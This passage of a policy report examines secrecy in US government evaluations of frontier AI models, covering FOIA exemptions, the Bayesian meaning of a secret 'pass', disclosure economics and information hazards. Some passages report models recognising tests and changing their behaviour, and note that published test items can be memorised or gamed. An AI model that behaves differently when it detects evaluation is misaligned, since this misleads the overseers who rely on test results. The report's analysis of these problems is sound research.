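| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 4 (commercial information) |

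None of the 30 matches the request for GOLD EAGLE's terms. Perhaps no company received written terms, or the search missed them. A requester can ask a court to decide whether an agency searched properly.

The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage it withholds. If a judge upheld the claim under Exemption 1 but rejected those under Exemptions 3 and 5, the framework would stay secret.

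Exemption 5 looks like a weak basis for withholding the framework, at least in its most familiar form, the deliberative process privilege. When OSTP (2021) used that privilege to withhold records from another requester, it said the information must be internal to the executive branch, precede the agency's decision, and be a direct part of the deliberation. The framework seems to fail the second condition, because the White House had announced in August that it was complete.

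The government could answer that the text was still changing. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the companies had come to review the "current draft", although Axios called the framework "recently completed". The Daily Signal listed the document's evolving nature among the defences of the secrecy. But according to the index, officials were still clearing trusted partners in mid-September. If they were applying the July 31 text by then, it is hard to describe that text as preceding a decision.

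In the same letter, the government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which falls under Exemption 5 and can cover finished documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, argued in August that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order have no executive privilege. The answer may depend on whether the seven pages were advice to the President or instructions for running a programme. The Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that an agency may choose to release a record even where the deliberative privilege applies.

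For Exemption 3, the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law encourages companies to share information about cyber threats by limiting their liability and protecting what they share from disclosure. It might cover a passage that repeats something a developer submitted, but it is harder to see how it covers seven pages of rules that officials wrote themselves. The Department of Justice notes in its list of Exemption 3 statutes that judges do not always agree on which laws qualify.

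The government's strongest claim is probably the one covering the draft order. The draft predates the signed order by nine days, and officials said it includes a discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, about legal authorities. Exemption 5 commonly covers drafts and legal advice.

The draft is an odd answer to the request, though, because it predates both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The group had asked which laws authorise the two programmes, and the government cited this draft as the record on the subject. If the search was thorough, the four agencies hold no later document that identifies the legal basis for either programme, except possibly the framework itself. That would matter more to critics than most of what officials redacted.

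The trusted-partner messages are emails, plus one letter from the Commerce Department, telling developers which organisations could use a covered model before its release. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that developers gave ONCD for national security purposes. Exemption 4 protects commercial information "obtained from a person", in the words of the Department of Justice, and a customer list is a typical example. The exemption claim is therefore fairly strong for the names. It is weaker for anything else in the 46 pages, such as the conditions of access or an official's reasons for approving a partner, because that information would have come from the government.

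Officials had begun approving partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. If the index uses "covered" as the order does, they were also already treating at least one model as covered, more than a month before the order's 60-day deadline for setting the threshold. Outsiders had known since late June that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting some models to trusted partners. The index also shows that officials sent 28 messages clearing such partners over twelve weeks.

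### How could the framework be unclassified in August and exempt as classified in October?

The official's August remark suggests that at least some of the framework was unclassified on August 3. The quoted words mention only unclassified "things", not the framework, but the official was explaining why the White House would not publish it. If the whole text had been classified, saying so would have been a simpler and stronger answer.

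One explanation is that the framework always contained some classified text. It has to refer to covered models, and any sentence revealing the NSA's threshold or testing methods would be classified because the benchmarking process is. An official might have called the document unclassified because most of it was. In that case, the companies at the August 4 meeting either sent people with clearances or saw a version without the sensitive lines. This would justify redacting those lines, which the group says it doesn't want, but it would not easily justify withholding all seven pages.

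Officials may instead have classified the text after August, which the rules allow even after someone has requested a record. Since they had already shown the text to several companies, they would find it harder to argue that disclosure would damage national security. They could still argue it, because sharing a text with a few companies bound to confidentiality is different from making it public.

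Another possibility is that the government claimed too much, and some or all of the pages were never properly classified. In the letter, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, officials wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase falls between the standards for Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). The wording may only be careless, but it leaves the classification level unclear. Bot Mutiny's account also doesn't give the date of classification or the classifying official's name, which would help most in telling these explanations apart.

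The same problem is more acute for the trusted-partner messages. Government staff may not send classified information over ordinary email. If the names were classified when the messages were sent, the officials and developers must have used an approved system, and the recipients needed clearances. Otherwise, the messages were unclassified when sent and somebody classified them later. A later decision could rest on the rule about compilations. Revealing that one hospital has access to a model may be harmless, but the full list might show an attacker which organisations lack it. That argument would be reasonable for a complete list but would not obviously cover each of 28 separate messages.

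Based on the public evidence, the most likely explanation seems to be that the framework mixes classified and unclassified material, because the order ties a classified threshold to an unclassified programme. Other explanations remain possible.

### What a judge can examine

A judge could settle much of this by reading the 60 pages of records in private, which would take an afternoon. The classification markings should show who classified the framework, when, and at what level. The judge could also check whether officials could have released the procedural passages without revealing the threshold, and whether the messages contain anything beyond customers' names.

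Judges sometimes go further. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense*, a dispute over Exemption 4, the judge let the requester take up to three depositions (questioning of witnesses under oath). The judge then privately read documents the parties had selected. A similar order here could test whether developers keep their partners' names confidential. Exemption 1 is harder to overcome, and an anonymous official's remark to a reporter is unlikely to outweigh a detailed sworn statement from the government.

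Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and no later one is known.

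## What does a result tell you when the test is secret?

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "passed" a government review under the unpublished framework. People who can't see the test can learn little from this, because the result's value depends on how often the test would have caught a dangerous model, and the announcement doesn't include that figure.

### What a pass is worth

This example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, so each has a 10% chance of being dangerous before it is tested. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so it wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe models and passes the other 855.

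If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, it misses ten. The group that passes then contains 865 models, and about 1.2% of them are dangerous. If the test catches only 30%, it misses 70, and about 7.6% of the 925 models that pass are dangerous. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

chance of danger after a pass = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance of danger before the test, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A pass lowers the chance of danger by almost nine tenths on the stronger test and by about a quarter on the weaker one.

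An outsider who doesn't know the catch rate can't tell which of these applies. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely could average them and get about 4.5%. But someone who trusts the agency will lean toward 1.2% and someone who distrusts it toward 7.6%, so the announcement won't settle an argument between them.

A flag would be more informative than a pass. It would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 67% on the stronger test and to 40% on the weaker one, and both figures are alarming.

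In a mature field, knowing that a system passed a test can be enough, because everyone knows the standard procedure. AI testing is not yet a mature field. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on CAISI's draft guidance by March 2026, said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". So when the details of a test are secret, outsiders can't assume that the testers followed a standard procedure.

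### What determines the catch rate

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Several cover details that directly affect whether a test would catch a dangerous model: how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, how many items they used, which version they tested and where they set the threshold.

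How much effort testers put into elicitation can reverse a test result. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model could process on each hacking task. It then estimated how long a task could be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to succeed 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If an agency treated eight hours as dangerous, the same models would pass with the smaller token budget and fail with the larger one.

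AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger computing budget, so a test with a fixed budget may miss more of each new generation's ability. On one healthcare benchmark, though, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A score that levels off doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, the rules of the test may have kept the model from using the extra computing well.

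Testers can also inflate a score by tuning prompts on the same questions that produce it, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the UK. It adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and may do so without mentioning it. A reader who knew the full test procedure therefore still couldn't be sure that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

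A good result rules out less when the test is small. If a model breaches none of five test networks, its true success rate on similar networks could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it breaches none of 20, that upper limit falls to about 14%. The number of attempts also matters, because a real attacker can usually try again. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts will almost certainly fail a single try, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50.

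A result also depends on which version of the model was tested. Developers often submit a model before they have finished it, and McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier versions are often less capable than the one the public gets. A test with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could do, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring what someone who defeats them could do. But the version without safeguards doesn't always score higher, and on two chemical and biological tests in an OpenAI system card, it scored lower.

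### Hidden thresholds

A threshold can weaken an otherwise excellent test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test has 20 networks, and that the chance of breaching each one is 60% for a dangerous model and 20% for a safe one. The agency has to choose how many breaches it will tolerate.

| Agency flags a model that breaches | Dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
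| 8 or more networks | 98% | 0.2% |
| 14 or more networks | 25% | 7.7% |

The networks, the models and the testers' effort are the same in both rows. An outsider who knew everything about the test except the threshold still couldn't tell what a pass meant.

Publishing the score would largely solve this problem, because readers could then apply their own threshold. A model that breached 11 of the 20 networks would pass under the looser rule, but a reader who knew that score and the usual scores of dangerous and safe models would put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 97%.

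An agency can also change a secret threshold from one model to the next. Outsiders who saw ten passes in a row would not know whether developers were building safer models or officials had relaxed the standard. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether they fixed their thresholds before running the test. They also want developers to explain what scores above and below the threshold mean, since one can be stronger evidence than the other. In their example, a score below 60% on a laboratory test is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it.

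Review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so a model above the secret threshold can still be released to the public afterwards. Its release therefore doesn't show that it scored below the threshold.

### What silence means when the holder is free to publish

Whoever holds the results may also choose which ones to announce. The stronger test from the first example catches a dangerous model 90% of the time. If a developer ran it five times and reported only a pass, the effective catch rate would drop to 59%, because a dangerous model would pass at least once 41% of the time, assuming independent runs.

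Economists have studied this kind of selective disclosure since the early 1980s, and their early result was hopeful. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may be vague or say nothing, but can't lie. If a box holds three apples, the seller can get a better price by saying "at least three" than by staying silent. The same is true of any number above zero, so buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, and the seller therefore labels every box that contains apples.

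The equivalent in AI testing would be a developer publicly known to have tested its model. If the result was the best possible, the developer would publish it. Outsiders would then think a little worse of models without a published result, which would give the developer of the next-safest model a reason to publish, and so on down the scale. Only the developer with the worst result would stay silent, and outsiders could infer the result from that.

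Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. In a second case, where the buyer can absorb only a few of many facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Readers could reasonably make the same assumption about a system card that gives five benchmark results out of forty.

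These results depend on the strong assumptions that outsiders know the holder has a test result and can check what it publishes. Grossman excluded claims such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" because they are too vague to verify. The claim "passed review" is also too vague to verify. Milgrom noted that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where the buyer can't for others to explore.

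### What silence means when the rules may forbid publication

Dye (1985) considers a version of that case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In his theory, some managers have no information to disclose and can't prove it, so those with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed. In the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith points out that the theory also covers managers who have information but can't credibly convey it. An agency ordered not to publish is in much the same position.

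A simple version for AI testing rests on these assumptions:

- The holder of a result knows the model's risk, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst possible).
- The holder wants outsiders to think the risk is low, and cares about nothing else.
- The holder can't lie, and outsiders can check whatever it publishes.
- With probability q the rules forbid publication, regardless of how risky the model is.
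- Outsiders know q, but when they see silence they can't tell "forbidden" from "unwilling".

When outsiders see no result, they assume some level of risk, t. Whoever holds a result and is free to publish it will publish if the true risk is below t, because that makes the model look safer than silence would, and will stay silent if the risk is above t.

Silence therefore has two sources. With probability q the rules impose it, and the average risk of those models is 1/2. With probability (1 − q)(1 − t) the holder chooses it, and the average risk is halfway between t and 1, or (1 + t)/2. Outsiders' estimate has to equal the weighted average of the two:

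t = [q/2 + (1 − q)(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − t)]

This simplifies to (1 − t)² = qt². Taking square roots gives 1 − t = t√q, and so t = 1/(1 + √q).

If q is 0.25, t is two thirds, so holders conceal the riskiest third of their results even when they are free to publish them. The table gives the outcome for other values, which are also illustrative.

| Chance that the rules forbid publication (q) | Share of results that free holders conceal | Risk that outsiders assume from silence | Share of silences that are voluntary |
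|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Only the very worst | 1.00 | All |
| 1% | 9% | 0.91 | 90% |
| 25% | 33% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 81% | 47% | 0.53 | 10% |

When q is zero, the hopeful result holds again. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) likewise treats Grossman's and Milgrom's result as the limiting case of Dye's theory. But even if the rules forbid publication only 1% of the time, holders who are free to publish still conceal the riskiest 9% of results. When q is close to one, silence is so common that outsiders learn almost nothing from it, and they assume a risk barely above the average of 0.5.

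### Where the theory fits AI testing badly

The assumption that prohibition is unrelated to risk is probably the least realistic, because officials have more reason to suppress an alarming result than a dull one. If they suppress alarming results more often, silence indicates a higher risk than the formula implies. A ban on all reports about American models, whatever their scores, would fit the assumption better.

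The assumed motive is also too simple. CAISI has no product to sell and might want to publish a worrying result. Developers want to look safe, but they also want customers to know how capable their models are, and a high hacking score can advertise that. Smith notes that business managers disclose bad news more often than these theories can explain, perhaps to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. A developer that expects to release many more models could face the same pressures.

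Publishing a result can itself do harm, such as by helping attackers or competitors. This alone is enough to keep bad results hidden, even when everyone knows that the holder is free to publish. In a standard version that Smith sets out, every disclosure harms the holder by the same amount. If that harm equals 0.1 on the risk scale used above, holders conceal the riskiest fifth. In AI testing, publishing a more dangerous result probably does more harm to security, which would give holders another reason to conceal the worst results.

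The people who hold a secret test's results don't know the model's true risk either. They know only its score, and if they put little effort into testing, they may in good faith publish a reassuring score for a dangerous model. Disclosing more wouldn't correct that unless it included the test method.

Penalties for concealment may discourage disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied sellers who must compensate buyers if someone later discovers that they withheld information. Over a wide range of conditions, higher damages made sellers disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product they know little about. The public would not usually receive such payments from an AI developer, so a fine might work better than this result suggests.

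Outsiders can sometimes tell whether an organization is forbidden to publish its results or is choosing not to. The instruction that halted CAISI's reports reportedly left developers free to publish their own results, so it does not explain a developer's silence. Outsiders have to guess the reason for CAISI's own silence. Publishing the text of the instruction would help even if every score stayed secret, because outsiders could then treat silence on the forbidden subjects as uninformative and silence on any other subject as, once again, a sign of bad news.

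## Which parts of an evaluation are dangerous to publish?

Outsiders could judge an evaluation much better if they had its method, scores and threshold. Some of that information would also help attackers, foreign governments, or a developer that wants to pass the test without making its model safer. Test items and working attack techniques are the most dangerous to publish, while naming the law under which an agency acts seems harmless.

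### The case for secrecy

The most direct danger is that an attacker can learn from a result what works. Someone who wants to use AI for a cyberattack has to choose among many models, ways of prompting them, and stages of the attack at which a model might help or waste time. A detailed government report would spare them much of that search. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an attention hazard: pointing to the most potent facts adds risk even if they are already public. He distinguishes it from a data hazard, where the specific content is dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A bare test score could be an idea hazard, where learning that something is possible may be enough to start people working on it.

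Tests can also uncover flaws that nobody has fixed. If a report explained how testers got past a model's safeguards, readers could use the same method until the developer blocked it. Tests built by the NSA may draw on secret knowledge of foreign hacking tools, or on software flaws that the agency has found and kept to itself. Publishing items from these tests would show foreign governments what the agency knows, and perhaps how it found out.

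Publishing results also helps rivals, which Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard. Other developers would learn from an unreleased model's scores how far ahead its maker is, and foreign governments would learn how far ahead the United States is.

Publishing test items can also ruin the test, because later models may memorise the answers in training. If a model could solve 40% of a 100-item test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 30 published items, it will score 30 plus 40% of the other 70, or 58%. On a test of dangerous abilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer could also cause the opposite error by training the model to refuse the published questions while leaving the ability intact.

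Test-makers often respond by keeping some items private. The industry consortium MLCommons splits the prompts in its main safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official set (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). Items withheld for this reason need not stay secret for long. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that existing tests could no longer measure what new models can do. Testers could publish the items they retire, unless the contents are themselves dangerous.

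Finally, US reviews of unreleased models depend on developers' cooperation. A developer that expected the government to publish its results could decline to take part, and officials would then learn less. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of specialists, adds that fear of liability gives companies strong reasons to suppress information about risks. This argument for secrecy is strong for information that belongs to the developer but much weaker for rules that the government wrote. Developers evidently tolerate some exposure, since they publish results on dangerous abilities in their own system cards.

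### When publication helps defenders more

Attackers and defenders can both use what a tester publishes. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain what determines which side gains more from AI research. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, and it helps defenders more if a good countermeasure exists and they can put it in place. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the vendor can write a patch and send it to every user. They warned that this may not hold for AI research, where some weaknesses that attackers exploit have no patch.

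Their reasoning supports more openness about hacking evaluations than about biology evaluations. If a report shows that models can now complete an attack that would take an expert 20 hours, hospitals and banks can respond by patching faster and isolating their most important systems. There is no comparably quick response to a report that a model can help someone make a pathogen, because new vaccines and laboratory controls usually take months or years.

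Once a model is public, attackers can test it themselves, so a published evaluation mainly saves them time. It may still save them a lot if the government's testers spent weeks drawing out the model's abilities. If the developer has released the weights, it can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

Most later proposals set several levels of access instead of a choice between publishing and withholding. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, sorted the contents of biology evaluations into three tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

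| Audience | What the forum would generally share |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, type of test, models tested, example tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, ways of enhancing the model |
| Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

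The forum's members have a commercial interest in keeping methods and data private, and they would widen access only when highly confident that it is safe. Yet even their public tier would allow a fairly full report on an American model. CAISI is not known to have published such a report since 2024.

### Items and methods

Outsiders want to see test items to judge whether a test is hard and relevant. A chemistry test might ask for textbook facts or for the kind of troubleshooting that normally takes years of lab experience, and the same score would mean very different things in each case. One or two examples, redacted if necessary, may be enough to show which kind of test it is. McCaslin and colleagues offer a sample question that hides the organism and the technique but leaves the form of the task visible, and they note that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. If material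 is too sensitive to publish, they suggest that testers show it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the public report.

*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how much hazardous biomedical detail models will reveal, has a more open release policy that covers the scoring rubric, the analysis code, the overall results and descriptions of all 24 scenarios, with placeholders replacing the dangerous specifics.

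Most of what outsiders need to know about an evaluation's method isn't dangerous to publish. An attacker can't learn how to do anything from the computing budget, the number of attempts, the model version or the state of the safeguards. But a prompt or training recipe that makes a model better at hacking is also useful to hackers, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Many of the Frontier Model Forum's experts wanted such techniques to be public, but there was no consensus, so the forum suggested publishing only the hours of effort and the general approach, such as giving the model tools.

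Developers also leave out much that would probably be safe to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were weak on example items and elicitation conditions. Each also included useful details that the other two omitted, which suggests that developers often left details out for reasons other than danger.

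### Scores and thresholds

An overall score lets readers apply their own threshold, and its main drawback is the attention it draws. US officials apparently accepted that drawback in July, when CAISI published hacking scores for Mythos Preview. A detailed breakdown is riskier. If a model is poor at most stages of an attack but excellent at one, an attacker can use a table of results by stage to see where the model would help most.

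The forum would also let the amount of detail depend on the result. Some experts want fuller disclosure when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers might publish little more than an overall level of risk. This is sensible for any single report, but readers who know the policy can take a lack of detail as a sign of an alarming result. An agency could prevent this by fixing the level of detail before running the test, but it would then have to publish less about safe models or more about dangerous ones.

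Officials have a reason to hide the threshold from developers. If, for example, the NSA flagged any model that breached eight of 20 test networks, a developer that knew this might train its model to breach only seven. But under Executive Order 14409 developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered, and they learn a little more about where the threshold lies from each answer. The secrecy therefore hides the threshold from the public more effectively than from developers, even though the public has no model to adjust.

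A better objection is that a foreign government might learn from the exact threshold what the NSA thinks American networks can withstand. Officials could still describe the threshold in general terms, or announce each time they changed it, so that outsiders could interpret a series of passes. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts American secrecy with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI into risk tiers are public. The comparison is imperfect because the EU's tiers don't depend on secret tests of hacking ability.

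### Decisions, participants and legal authority

If an agency publishes its decision about a model, outsiders can see whether a bad result has consequences. The reasons for the decision can be more sensitive, at least for a while. When Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June, a technical explanation might have helped attackers find the alleged jailbreak. A non-technical explanation would probably have been safe, especially since the press was already describing the problem. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that details of a vulnerability can go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months, far sooner than the ten-year default for classified information.

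Publishing the names of the developers in the voluntary framework poses little security risk. A press account carried by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, already names six companies with access to the details. A list of trusted partners is more sensitive, because it would reveal which organisations lack access to an unreleased model and show attackers where they might steal it.

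Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would give attackers almost no useful information, and organisations that were left out need those criteria to find out whether they could qualify. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that no established criteria exist.

The legal authority for an evaluation seems to be the safest part to disclose. Statutes are already public, and knowing which one an agency relies on doesn't help anyone attack a network. A company needs that information to decide whether it must comply and whether to sue. Officials can name the law without releasing their lawyers' advice, which they may want to keep confidential.

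### Targeted redaction and the mosaic argument

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued for this kind of sorting. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that officials should hide anything that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack. But Londoño wants specific restrictions rather than a secret process, and would publish the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art" and the criteria used in evaluations. Londoño argues that if a review is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, people have to be able to examine it. Otherwise they may suspect favouritism whether a model passes or fails. The proposal's weakness is that "criteria" could include the classified threshold.

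Semafor made a similar case in August, observing that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The comparison with cars supports openness less than it seems to. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by using software that recognised the standard test conditions, a case that McCaslin and colleagues also cite. Outside researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on the road. A public procedure can thus make cheating easier, but outsiders can catch it if they can run their own tests.

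The best reply to Londoño is the mosaic argument, that someone can uncover a secret by combining pieces of information that are harmless separately. Suppose an agency publishes the average score of five models, 40%, and later the average of four of them, 35%. Anyone can then work out that the fifth model's unpublished score is 60%, because 5 × 40 − 4 × 35 = 60.

A mosaic that combined different kinds of release would be more worrying. If one report broke down hacking scores by industry and another gave the number of trusted partners in each industry, a reader could look for the industry where models hack best and the fewest defenders have help. An official reviewing each report separately might approve both.

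An official disclosure can be harmful even when the press has already reported the same information. In a 1975 ruling quoted in Syfert's *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, a federal appeals court distinguished a reporter's guess from a statement by someone in a position to know officially. Official confirmation removes doubt, so an adversary can rely on the confirmed fact when interpreting other facts.

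The mosaic argument has no natural limit, since almost any fact could be a piece of something. The National Security Archive, which collects and publishes declassified records, noted that the CIA was still telling courts decades later that declassifying its 1947 budget would damage national security. The courts had generally agreed. Concealment can also become a piece of the mosaic. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable.

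Executive Order 13526 partly limits this argument, because officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if it reveals something new. An official who makes the argument should therefore be able to say what a reader could infer, and from which facts. This is easy in the example of the averages, where the agency could solve the problem by withholding the second average. It is much harder to think of a harmful inference that depends on knowing the legal authority for a review.

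### How far to trust official claims of harm

Outsiders usually can't check a claimed inference because they can't see all the information it depends on. They have to decide how far to trust the officials who make the claim, and the record is reason for caution.

In 1971 Solicitor General Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret 47-volume Defense Department history of US involvement in Vietnam. In a sealed brief, he listed 11 items whose disclosure he said would do serious harm. The Court refused to stop publication. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The lie behind the secrets*, Griswold wrote in 1989 that no damage had followed and that officials massively overclassified information, mainly to avoid embarrassment.

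The National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* compares Griswold's 11 claims with the documents. Griswold had warned of derogatory comments about allies with troops in Vietnam, especially South Korea, Thailand and Australia. The Archive found eight references to those countries in more than 1,000 pages of the diplomatic volumes, as later released, and none was derogatory. Griswold also objected to disclosing old military plans for Laos, which the government then printed in full in its own edition. Censors deleted a footnote about Soviet weapons in one place in that edition and left an identical one in another.

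However, the episode is an imperfect test of official claims, because Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the papers, held back the four volumes on peace negotiations. He feared that the administration would use their release as an excuse to end the talks. The lack of damage therefore doesn't show whether those volumes were dangerous. In *Triangulating the Boundaries of the Pentagon Papers*, Sims (1993) examined the government's sealed brief and found that many of its concerns were plainly inadequate but a few had substance. Sims also found that officials had apparently decided to sue before anyone could finish a detailed review of the papers.

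A cross-party inquiry, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), later made a broader criticism. Its 12 members included the conservative senator Jesse Helms and the former CIA director John Deutch. Its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, argued that the government could protect secrecy only by reducing it. The commission's *Chairman's Foreword* quotes Senator John Kerry on the thousands of documents a Senate committee had reviewed about prisoners of war and missing soldiers. Kerry thought that no more than a couple of hundred pages were still important to keep secret. The commission's congressional members introduced a bill (described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*) to give classification a basis in statute, but Congress did not pass it.

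Recent official figures don't show whether the problem has shrunk. The errors that Information Security Oversight Office inspectors report are mostly in paperwork, and don't show how many documents needed to be secret.

AI testing also differs from these older cases because an attacker could use a jailbreak the day it was published, whereas the Pentagon Papers were a history that ended in the 1960s. Officials who say a test item is dangerous therefore deserve more trust than Griswold's record would suggest. They deserve less trust when they say the same about definitions or legal authority, because avoiding embarrassment is at least as plausible a motive there as protecting security. Semafor's columnist suspected that the White House had little to hide because its methods were still rudimentary. If so, secrecy protects officials' reputations more than it protects computer networks from attack.

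Better records would make such claims easier to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that exceptions for information hazards can become a cover for selective secrecy. It proposes a public log of each restriction, listing what categories of material were withheld, who approved the decision and when it will be reconsidered. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) would let developers redact only narrowly defined sensitive information from outside evaluators' reports, and would have the evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Government testers could adopt both proposals without revealing any test items. A log entry for the voluntary framework could have shown in August whether anyone had classified it.

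## What can researchers and the public still find out?

Outsiders can still learn a lot about what frontier models can do, but very little about what the US government has found when testing them. Developers publish system cards, the British government publishes some of its tests, and a few independent groups examine models before release. Most of this work depends on developers' cooperation, and it reveals almost nothing about tests in classified settings.

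### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic notes which one it used in each test, so readers know whether a score reflects the model's underlying ability or what an ordinary user could get from it. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, though outside evaluators contributed to its decision to release the model.

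Two newer cards cover Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both section by section. His reviews, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), each have a heading for findings by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the first also has one for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Neither review has a heading for CAISI, the NSA or any other American agency. The cards may mention American tests in passing, but they don't seem to give the results their own section.

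Even when a card mentions the US government, readers may not learn much. OpenAI's June card for GPT-5.6 mentioned the government's request for a limited release, but readers could not tell from it what had worried officials.

Cards also explain thresholds poorly. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, teams used Mythos 5.2 on a problem about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and graders scored their reports. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was still below its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, but readers don't have the rule that connects the scores to that decision. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

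Anthropic also reported signs that Mythos 5.2 recognises when it is being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, a review of the model's internal workings suggested that this recognition had shaped one of its choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company says little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed as a result. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the other results in the card are too reassuring.

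OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is more helpful about which tests mattered, because it separates the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold from "additional informational assessments". But outsiders can't repeat some of the tests. For one, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Because the results were unpublished, the model can't have memorised them, but outsiders can't rerun the test now. Once the academics publish, later models may have seen the answers.

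### The nuclear classifier

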